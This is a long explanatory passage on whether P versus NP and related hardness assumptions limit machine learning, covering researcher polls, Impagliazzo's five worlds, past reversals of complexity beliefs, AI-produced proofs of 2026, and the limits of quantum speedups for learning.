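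It is unclear whether the new methods will go further. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP will still need new mathematics, while Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques.

### Polls and stated probabilities

Gasarch has polled researchers about P and NP three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP, nine thought P = NP, and 22 gave no opinion. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, mainly because fewer people declined to answer. Of the 70 people who chose a side in 2002, 87% had already chosen P ≠ NP. Among those Gasarch counted as experts, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019, and most also believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The respondents were mostly judging the same evidence.

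Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH in 2026, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP the same year.

The drop of two percentage points is surprisingly small. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so refuting ETH rules out only possibilities in which P ≠ NP. Someone who was 97% sure of P ≠ NP and 90% sure of ETH would have given a 7% chance to P ≠ NP without ETH and a 3% chance to P = NP. After ETH is refuted, they should think P ≠ NP only 70% likely. To end at 95%, they would have to have been only 40% sure of ETH. One can defend a smaller drop by arguing that ETH failed very narrowly, which is perhaps what one would expect if P ≠ NP. Unless they accept that argument, people who treated ETH as nearly certain should have lowered their confidence in P ≠ NP by more than two percentage points.

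In December, Fortnow wrote on the blog he shares with Gasarch that he still believes P ≠ NP, expects no proof in his lifetime, and would be happy to be wrong about either. His reason, which he says is not a proof, is that an algorithm that could find a solution in a mostly unstructured search space "just doesn't seem possible".

The two disagree sharply about the prospects for a proof. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow maintains that nobody has even a viable approach. In June he supported this by pointing to the "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize problems. AI had solved two of the prize problems by the end of November, which weakens that part of his argument. Readers also objected to his point that a proof must rule out infinitely many algorithms, since Turing's short proof about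 the halting problem does the same. As another reader replied, Turing's proof deals with programs that may run for any length of time, and results about limited time are much harder to prove.

### What learning would gain if P equalled NP

If P = NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast enough to use, a computer could determine whether any circuit with at most s gates correctly labels every example in a given set. This problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it on the examples. To find the circuit itself, the computer would check whether a suitable one has a description starting with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and do the same for each later bit. Repeating the search for different values of s would give the smallest circuit that fits the data.

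A circuit with 1,000 gates and 1,000 inputs takes about 26,000 bits to describe, so finding it would take about 26,000 questions. By the PAC learning formula, if some circuit of this size is always right, about 1.8 million random examples are enough for the computer to choose, with 99% probability, a circuit that is at least 99% accurate. If no small circuit fits perfectly, the computer could look for the one with the fewest errors, which is again a search problem in NP. Such a computer could learn any rule of moderate size, even one based on a cipher.

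The learner would still need the examples. In the earlier case where separate coin tosses determine the labels, it would guess about half of the unseen labels correctly, like any other learner. The smallest circuit might also do badly on inputs unlike those in the training data. And if the algorithm were galactic, nothing would change in practice.

### Five possible worlds

P ≠ NP would not by itself make learning hard in the cases that matter, because it concerns only the worst case. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists could prove, and nobody has ruled any of them out since. He compared them by imagining a teacher who tries to embarrass the brilliant young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem he cannot solve.

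| World | What holds there | What the teacher can do | Learning rules that have small circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful | Nothing, since Gauss solves whatever the teacher can check | Feasible |
| Heuristica | NP has hard problems, but all are easy on average | Find a hard problem only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it | Feasible for typical rules |
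| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Set hard problems, but without knowing the answers | Feasible for typical rules |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key ciphers do not | Set hard problems and know the answers | Hard even for typical rules |
| Cryptomania | Public-key ciphers exist | Also share secrets with another pupil while Gauss listens | Hard even for typical rules |

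A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, because reversing it means factoring the product. In the table, "typical rules" are rules drawn at random by an efficient process that the learner knows, and the inputs also come from such a process. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can predict the further output of any such process from its earlier output. If they do exist, theorists can use them to build rules with a secret key that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. No efficient learner can predict the labels these rules give much better than a coin toss, even if it can choose the inputs.

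A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out little more than Algorithmica. We could still live in Heuristica or Pessiland, where typical rules are learnable. Even the worst-case hardness of improper learning may not follow from P ≠ NP. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that the usual reductions cannot derive it unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that an infinite series of seemingly ever harder classes built on NP has only finitely many different levels. Few theorists expect such a collapse. A more flexible kind of reduction, which queries the learner over several rounds, might still work, but it would also turn every problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function, and so prove that we do not live in Pessiland. Hirahara's theorem, on which the Ingenia theorem relies, is consistent with these limits on reductions because it restricts the length of the learned program.

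Learning can be hard for typical rules only if one-way functions exist, and one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. Someone who is 96% sure that P ≠ NP should therefore be at most 96% sure that learning is hard in this sense, and less sure if Heuristica or Pessiland seems at all likely.

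## How often have beliefs about hardness turned out wrong?

How much to trust experts on P and NP depends partly on how often their earlier beliefs about hardness were right. Theorists have been badly wrong several times. But nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem proved NP-hard, and only a few of the discoveries that showed theorists were wrong led to faster programs.

### Beliefs that fell

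The schoolbook method multiplies two n-digit numbers using about n² single-digit products. As Scientific American recounts, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov described his conjecture that no method could do better at a Moscow seminar in 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, disproved it within a week. Karatsuba and Ofman (1962) published the result in *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*.

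The schoolbook method uses four products to multiply 12 by 34, while Karatsuba's method uses three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two from the third gives 10, the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly and multiplied the same way, which takes about n^1.585 steps for n-digit numbers. For 1,024-digit numbers, this cuts the number of products from about a million to 59,000. Software for large numbers uses Karatsuba's method.

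Kolmogorov's conjecture was prominent, but few people had tested it. *Surprising Results* (Gasarch, 2005) lists faster multiplication among 32 surprises in the theory of computing. A reader named Siva objected that people had only recently begun multiplying long numbers by computer and had not tried very hard to speed it up.

Opinion about linear programming was less settled. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best solution under constraints on weighted sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The simplex method worked well in practice, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it sometimes takes exponential time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and repeatedly shrinks it. Simplex was still faster in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced a polynomial-time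 method that was also practical.

In the 1980s theorists were wrong about what a machine can do with very little memory. A machine that can make lucky guesses but remember only a few numbers can confirm that a route leads from A to B by guessing the route one point at a time. Confirming that there is no route seemed to require remembering every point it had ruled out. Lipton (2009), in *Surprises in Mathematics and Theory*, recalls that most theorists thought such machines could not confirm this in general. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved in 1987 that they can. If the machine knows that exactly 700 points are reachable from A, it can guess 700 different points in order, confirm a route to each, and check that none of them is B. It finds this count in a similar way, by counting the points reachable within one step, then two, and so on.

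Some wrong beliefs concerned approximate answers to NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest tour of n points in the plane is NP-hard, and according to Gasarch, most people thought that polynomial-time methods could not get arbitrarily close to the shortest length. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell each found a way to do it in 1996. László Lovász told Lipton that the discovery could have come years earlier, because it needed no new tools.

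László Babai's 2015 algorithm for graph isomorphism was a major advance but did not overturn a firm belief. The problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. For networks of n points, the best earlier method took about 2^√(n log n) steps. Babai's takes 2^((log n)^c) for a fixed c, which Harald Helfgott showed can be 3. Theorists already had evidence that the problem was not NP-hard, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if it were. Ignoring constant factors, Babai's method is faster only for networks of more than about six million points, and earlier programs were already fast on most networks.

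The SIKE cryptosystem failed much more abruptly. It let two people agree on a secret key, and its designers hoped it would resist quantum computers. To break it, an attacker had to find a hidden path between two elliptic curves, given some extra information about where the path sends certain points. The underlying scheme dated from 2011, and in early July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new ciphers. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on one processor core. Their attack needed the extra information, so it did not solve the general problem of finding paths between curves.

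In 2025 Ryan Williams overturned a long-standing view of how much memory a computation needs. Since 1975 the best general result had been that t steps on a standard theoretical machine need at most about t/log t cells of memory. Williams reduced this to about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is 6.3 million cells instead of 25 billion, ignoring constant factors. Researchers had proved that the 1975 approach could not go lower, but in the proof they assumed that each intermediate result needs its own space. Williams used a technique by James Cook and Ian Mertz that adds intermediate results to memory already in use and later subtracts them. The low-memory version takes vastly longer to run, so it has no practical use.

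### Beliefs that held

People expected a fast test for prime numbers long before they had one with a complete proof. Randomized tests worked well from the 1970s, and in 1976 Gary Miller gave a polynomial-time test without randomness that relied on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena removed that assumption in 2002 with a new algorithm. In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Fortnow calls this a surprising proof of an unsurprising theorem. According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so Miller's test no longer needs an assumption either. Programmers still mostly use randomized tests because they are faster.

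Theorists were more divided about the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. But if 1% of the constraints have to fail, a chain of 100 constraints has about a 63% chance of containing a failure. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most a fraction ε can.

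In 2010, a subexponential algorithm for unique games made some theorists doubt the conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version, and a commenter on Fortnow's post said they had gone from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". Aaronson writes that Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture, though many colleagues did. OpenAI's proof in October 2026 therefore confirmed a view that was popular but far from unanimous.

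Experts found it even harder to predict when a proof would come. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that he expected one by 2011 when asked in 2006, and by 2026 when asked in 2016. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that when a friend texted Minzer on September 11 to ask whether he was close to settling the question, Minzer at first thought it was a joke.

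In the same release, OpenAI proved that L = BPL. L contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and BPL contains those it can solve with the same memory, random bits and a small chance of error. For example, a computer can test whether two rooms in a maze are connected by walking at random from one of them, storing little more than the current room and the number of steps taken. In a maze of a million rooms, a room number takes only 20 bits. L = BPL means that randomness never makes more problems solvable with this much memory. Aaronson writes that its truth "was never in serious doubt". But according to Gasarch, theorists once thought that randomness made more problems solvable in polynomial time, until work in the late 1980s showed that it probably does not.

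### False alarms and faster computing

Some announced breakthroughs were mistakes. On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that appeared to solve some versions of learning with errors (LWE) in polynomial time. If it had worked, it would have undermined one of the main assumptions used to show that learning problems are hard. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in one of the algorithm's nine steps, and Chen could not fix the error.

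The P versus NP problem has attracted many failed proofs. Gerhard Woeginger collected 116 claimed solutions from 1986 to 2016. Of these, 61 were meant to show that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP. Leading experts took Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof of P ≠ NP in August 2010 seriously enough to examine it closely, and they found fundamental gaps within about a week.

Errors in less prominent proofs can last much longer. Lipton gives the example of Henri Dulac's 1923 proof of a theorem about differential equations. Nobody found its fatal flaw until 1981, and other mathematicians later proved the theorem correctly. A failed proof is therefore not evidence against its conclusion, though a long run of failed proofs does show that the problem is difficult.

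The factoring records of September 2026 changed what attackers can do but did not change any belief about hardness. The previous public record for numbers of the kind used in RSA keys, set in 2020, was 829 bits. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits 16 days later, both with the help of AI agents. They used a known method and adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. By the usual estimate of the method's running time, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much computing as factoring an 829-bit one. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys today, would take about 35 billion times as much as factoring an 896-bit one.

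### What the surprises have in common

The table compares the changes in growth rate, including some of the results of October 2026.

| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Proved NP-hard? | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1960 | n² | n^1.585 | No | Yes |
| Linear programming, 1979 | Exponential | Polynomial | No | Through later methods |
| Tours in the plane within 1% of the shortest, 1996 | No known polynomial-time method | Nearly linear | Only the exact version | Little |
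| Graph isomorphism, 2015 | 2^√(n log n) | 2^((log n)³) | No | No |
| Breaking SIKE, 2022 | Exponential | Polynomial | No | Yes |
| Memory for t steps, 2025 | t/log t | √(t log t) | Does not apply | No |
| 3-SAT, 2026 | 2^(0.386n) | 2^o(n) | Yes | No |
| 3SUM, 2026 | n² | n^1.9992 | No | No |
| Multiplication, 2026 | n log n | n(log n)^(1−κ), with tiny κ | No | No |

3-SAT is the only NP-hard problem in the table with a surprising exact algorithm, and that algorithm is still far from polynomial. The two problems whose exact solutions went from exponential to polynomial time, linear programming and breaking SIKE, had never been proved NP-hard. This fits the view that an NP-hardness proof is much better evidence of difficulty than the lack of a known fast algorithm.

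The best known results for some heavily studied problems have also changed very little. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n steps are enough to multiply two n-bit numbers, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved it in 2019. OpenAI then reduced the time by a factor of (log n)^κ, with κ equal to 2⁻⁸². Gasarch reports on Computational Complexity that other contributors soon raised κ to 2^−14.38, but the saving for million-bit numbers is still only about 0.014%. He also cites a version of the travelling salesman problem where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In 1976 two researchers independently found a method that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length. The first improvement to that guarantee, in 2020, lowered 1.5 by 10⁻³⁶.

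A breakthrough with no practical value can still lead to a useful one, as Khachiyan's method did within five years. But in the table, only Karatsuba's method and the attack on SIKE were useful straight away.

SIKE is the most worrying precedent for hardness results about learning that rely on cryptography, because its underlying problem was found to be easy within a month of SIKE passing an official review. But SIKE was relatively new and revealed extra information that the attack exploited. Unstructured lattice problems are older and give an attacker less information to exploit, so a similar break is less likely, though still possible.

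### Why a simple count misleads

We can't estimate an error rate from these cases, because people remember surprises and forget most of the theorems that came out as expected. Fortnow made this objection in 2018 to theorists who cited past surprises as a reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. He compared their reasoning to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. One less surprising result concerns the problem of pairing n workers with n jobs when each worker can do only some of them. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof by five researchers that many processors working in parallel can solve this problem extremely quickly without random choices. The proof settled a major question, but it didn't upset many expectations because a randomized method had existed since the 1980s.

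Gasarch found that which results people considered surprising depended heavily on when they had been in graduate school. A linear-time method for finding the median of a list astonished theorists in the early 1970s, but it no longer impresses the undergraduates who learn it.

A list drawn up in advance gives a fairer count. Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook listed twelve problems that nobody had solved in polynomial time or proved NP-hard. By 2025 researchers had found polynomial-time algorithms for five of them, including linear programming and primality testing, and had proved another five NP-hard. The other two, including graph isomorphism, were still open. For problems of this kind, then, the lack of a known fast algorithm was little evidence of whether one existed.

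The same book lists more than 300 problems already known to be NP-hard, and none of them has since gained a polynomial-time algorithm. This is one piece of evidence rather than 300, since a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Refutations can also overlap. A single algorithm refuted both ETH and SETH, and a faster way of finding triangles refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures.

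Counting only settled conjectures adds a further bias. A single fast enough algorithm would refute ETH, but a proof of ETH would also prove that P ≠ NP. Theorists can find algorithms much more easily than they can prove such lower bounds, so even if most conjectures like ETH were true, nearly all of those settled so far would have turned out false.

### Whether AI changes the rate

For decades before 2026, reversals were rare. Commenting on Lipton's post in 2009, the complexity theorist Paul Beame could not think of many cases since the mid-1980s in which the conventional wisdom had proved wrong. Fortnow wrote in 2018 that there had been no surprises as large as the earlier ones since the early 1990s. Then in October 2026, AI systems refuted ETH and the 3SUM and APSP conjectures and beat n log n for multiplication. OpenAI also answered yes to a 2007 question by Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg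 about whether the right oracle would let a quantum computer carry out any transformation efficiently. Aaronson calls this "the opposite of what most of us expected".

AI has increased the number of questions settled each year, but not necessarily the share of beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The same systems also confirmed beliefs about hardness, including the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. In November, OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is exactly 9/4, which showed that the many theorists who expected 2 had been too optimistic about algorithms.

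OpenAI's October release gives an unusually good record of success and failure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried. It solved special cases of another 27%. By October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

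The success rate depends heavily on which problems people choose. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *First Proof submissions* that at least five of its ten attempts at another set of research problems were probably correct. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many others it had tried and failed to solve.

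A 9% success rate is remarkable for major open problems, but the model produced no publishable result on more than 3,600 of them. These failures are weak evidence that the problems are hard, because a few hours of computing is a short search and the systems keep improving. Fortnow and Gasarch remarked on October 7 that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. ETH was disproved less than three weeks later, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP followed in November.

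AI systems may also find methods that people would have missed. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that at least five are necessary. OpenAI later raised the minimum to six. Its model used an entirely different approach, although Gasarch had assumed that it searched for a larger network. Such results weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because people have failed to solve it for decades.

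Gasarch also asks whether AI failing to solve a problem for ten years would show that known techniques cannot solve it. He thinks it probably would not, because AI may never try every connection between different parts of mathematics, and companies may stop paying for the search.

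## Could quantum computers lift the limits?

The reversals of 2026 came from new algorithms for ordinary computers. A quantum computer would be a different kind of breakthrough, because it changes what a machine can do in a single step. A large enough one would undermine the hardness proofs that assume factoring is hard but, as far as anyone knows, leave most of the other limits on learning in place.

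### Amplitudes and interference

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, which combines the two. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be negative. Measuring the qubits destroys the superposition and gives a single string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

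A quantum computer can put all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of a 100-variable formula into superposition and check them in one pass, but a measurement then returns one random assignment and whether it works. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the same as for a blind guess. To do better, an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, without knowing in advance which are which. Many popular articles instead give the impression that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, as Aaronson notes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*.

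Quantum computers cannot solve any problem that is impossible for ordinary ones. *Quantum Computation* explains that an ordinary computer can calculate the amplitude of an outcome by adding up the contributions of all the paths that lead to it, one at a time. This takes little memory but may take exponential time, so the two kinds of machine differ only in efficiency.

### Grover's search and its limit

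Suppose one item in a list of N is marked, and the only way to find it is to query the list. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries on average. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about 0.785√N, or 785 for a million items. With four items, a single query is enough:

1. Give every item the same amplitude, 1/2.
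2. Query the list in a way that flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude. If the third item is marked, the amplitudes become 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2.
3. Replace each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The average is 1/4, so the amplitudes become 0, 0, 1, 0.

A measurement now always gives the third item. In a longer list of N items, each round at first adds about 2/√N to the marked item's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to √N.

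Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that no quantum algorithm can do essentially better. They first consider an algorithm that makes T queries to a list of N items, none of them marked. In each query, the squared amplitudes on the items add up to at most 1, so over all the queries some item receives a total of at most T/N. Marking that item changes the final state by at most 2T/√N. With a trillion items and 1,000 queries, the probability of any answer changes by at most 0.002, so the algorithm cannot reliably tell that anything is marked. This lower bound does not depend on any unproven assumption, so it also applies to every future quantum algorithm that can only query the list.

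### Quantum computers and NP-hard problems

Applied to 3-SAT with n variables, Grover's search takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 1.414ⁿ. That is slower than the 1.307ⁿ of the best ordinary algorithms, which use the formula's clauses instead of only checking whether assignments satisfy it. Grover's idea can also speed up some of those algorithms. In 1999 Uwe Schöning described a quick random trial that solves a satisfiable formula with probability of about (3/4)ⁿ. For 100 variables, an ordinary computer needs about three trillion trials and a quantum computer about two million, but both numbers grow exponentially as variables are added.

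Because 3-SAT algorithms can use the clauses, the lower bound for search doesn't prove that NP-hard problems are hard for quantum computers, though most theorists believe they are. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. *Theory of quantum computation* gives a common reason for thinking that BQP doesn't contain NP: solving NP-complete problems seems much like searching a space without structure, where Grover's method is the best possible.

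The refutation of ETH weakens that reason a little, because it showed that 3-SAT has structure that an ordinary algorithm can exploit at enormous sizes. The belief about BQP is also a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Aaronson points out that nobody knows whether a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems would imply that P = NP, or anything else surprising about ordinary computers.

### Shor's algorithm and the need for structure

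Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time by finding a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. The second remainder, halfway through the period, is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

For a 2,048-bit number, the period can be far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition, computes all the remainders and applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform. Contributions that fit the period reinforce one another and the rest cancel out, so a few runs are enough to find the period. A similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, which involves finding x given g, p and the remainder when gˣ is divided by p.

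Lists with such a regular pattern are extremely rare among all possible lists. A theorem from November 2026 shows that large quantum speedups need similarly rare inputs, at least when speed is measured by how many times an algorithm reads its input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) considers quantum algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question after T reads, each of which may cover many positions in superposition. On almost all random inputs, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm answers "yes", using a number of reads polynomial in T. A research system using an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof, and *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the Lean proof checker verified it.

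The ordinary algorithm, described in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is simple. The probability of a "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Turturean proved that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. The ordinary algorithm reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial and repeats until the remaining bits hardly matter.

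The theorem counts reads, not total computing time, and it doesn't cover search problems, which ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Blanc and colleagues cite a search problem from Yamakawa and Zhandry that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads, even though the data are random. Still, the theorem makes a general quantum speedup for learning from arbitrary data look unlikely. The data would need structure that a quantum computer can use, and photographs and text may not have that kind of structure.

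### Learning from quantum examples

Some of the theory assumes that the examples are quantum. A quantum example is a superposition of every possible input together with its label, weighted so that measuring it gives an ordinary random example. In 2004 Rocco Servedio and Steven Gortler proved that quantum examples cannot reduce the number of examples needed more than polynomially. Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf later showed that, for PAC learning, they reduce it by at most a constant factor. Learners can reduce it further if they also control the process that prepares the examples, but *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access* (2026) shows that they must be able to run the process backwards.

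The savings in time can be much larger. Servedio and Gortler also proved that if factoring is hard for ordinary computers, a quantum learner can learn some rules in polynomial time that no ordinary learner can learn that quickly. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, 2026) traces the field back to Nader Bshouty and Jeffrey Jackson, who used quantum examples to get around the known barriers to learning rules that join "and" terms with "or". Quantum examples also make some versions of LPN and LWE easy to solve.

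But photographs and text don't come as quantum examples, so the learner would have to build the superposition from ordinary data. For LPN and LWE, nobody knows how to do that without already knowing the hidden rule.

Physics experiments are an exception, because their data can be quantum. A quantum computer can store the states that an experiment produces and measure several together, which reveals patterns that separate measurements miss. *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* describes a demonstration on Google's Sycamore processor in which a quantum learner did exponentially better than any classical one at some such tasks. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) proves that even with classical data, no efficient classical learner can predict how certain quantum systems change over time, unless small classical circuits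 can solve every problem in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently.

### Speedups on ordinary data

In 2021, Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme proved the clearest quantum speedup for learning from ordinary examples. They designed a task for the purpose, hiding a simple rule behind discrete logarithms. In a small version, each number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2 modulo 11. A number is labeled "yes" if it is one of the first five powers, which are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, and "no" otherwise. The labels are five yeses followed by five noes when the numbers are sorted by exponent, but yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no when they are sorted by size.

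When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a quantum computer can still calculate the exponents and learn where the yeses begin. An ordinary learner can do little better than guess, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. The proof shows that quantum learning can be exponentially faster, but nobody expects useful data to look like this.

Claims of quantum speedups on more natural tasks have often failed. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm whose running time also grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data's size. It is still slower than the quantum algorithm, but only by a polynomial factor, so the exponential advantage is gone. The quantum algorithm relied on storing customers'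 ratings in a special format. Tang noticed that the same format lets an ordinary computer pick ratings at random with probability proportional to their squares, much as a quantum measurement does. If customers fall into a few broad types, a small sample of this kind is enough to make good recommendations. Aaronson, in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, points to this sampling technique as the part most likely to be useful elsewhere.

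Loading the data is another obstacle. Some quantum algorithms for linear equations with N unknowns take a number of steps that grows only as a power of log N, but reading N numbers takes N steps. For a billion numbers, log N is about 30, so reading would take nearly all the time. A quantum memory that can supply stored data in superposition would help, but *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ordinary processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the task directly.

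A third approach is to train a quantum circuit like a neural network, by adjusting the settings of its gates. In many circuits, the effect of a small adjustment shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. With 50 qubits, a typical effect might be 2⁻²⁵, or three parts in 100 million. Each measurement gives a random outcome, so detecting such an effect takes about 2⁵⁰ runs. At a million runs per second, measuring the effect of one adjustment to one gate would take about 36 years. Researchers have designed circuits that avoid the problem, but ordinary computers can simulate many of them.

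### The memory advantage of 2026

The strongest recent claim is that quantum computers can save memory. Zhao and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to learn as well as a small quantum computer from a stream of ordinary examples. For data with D features, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of log D, while a memory of size D^0.99 is too small for an ordinary computer. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and it holds even if the ordinary computer has unlimited time between examples.

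The method avoids storing the data. Suppose the data describe a table of 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and a million random examples each reveal one entry. Whenever the revealed entry is a yes, the quantum computer rotates that entry's amplitude by a thousandth of a half-turn, then discards the example. Each entry comes up about 1,000 times, so every yes entry ends up rotated by roughly a half-turn, which flips the sign of its amplitude. The no entries don't change. This has the same effect as the sign-flipping query in Grover's search, so the computer can run algorithms that need such queries. Making Q queries this way requires a number of examples proportional to Q² times the size of the table.

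An ordinary machine with a small memory fails on the hardest cases because each useful piece of information is spread over distant parts of the stream, and the machine cannot carry enough of what it has seen from one part to the next. If the data keep changing while the rule stays the same, a machine with too little memory also needs superpolynomially more examples and time.

Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical (error-corrected) qubits would replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers in two tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive and analysing gene activity in blood cells. These figures come from calculations on ordinary computers, because nobody has run the method on quantum hardware at this scale. They compared the method with general-purpose methods for ordinary computers, and programs tailored to each dataset might need less memory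 than those.

The practical advantage is much smaller than "exponential" suggests. At four bytes each, a million times 60 numbers take up 240 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. An ordinary computer that can hold the data takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice, as Zhao and colleagues accept. The theorem for classification also covers only linear classifiers, not the neural networks behind current AI. The saving could matter for much larger streams, but *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) stresses that it depends on how the hardware feeds ordinary data into the quantum computation as it runs.

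### What error correction costs

Physical qubits make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, far too often for a long calculation. Error correction combines many physical qubits into one logical qubit and repeatedly checks them for errors. This makes every operation much slower, and a square-root speedup may not make up for the delay.

Suppose we need to find the one candidate among N that passes a test of 1,000 operations. A graphics chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second can test 10¹² candidates per second. A quantum computer that takes 10 microseconds per logical operation can do only 100 rounds of Grover's search per second. The chip therefore takes N/10¹² seconds, and the quantum computer takes 0.785√N/100 seconds. These times are equal when N is about 6 × 10¹⁹, which takes either machine almost two years. The chip is faster for any smaller N. If 100 chips share the work,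 the break-even time rises to nearly 200 years.

The same figures apply to the orthogonal vectors problem, which underlies the quadratic bound for attention. Two lists of a million vectors each form 10¹² pairs, and Grover's search needs 785,000 rounds to find an orthogonal one. Those rounds would take over two hours, while the chip could test every pair in a second.

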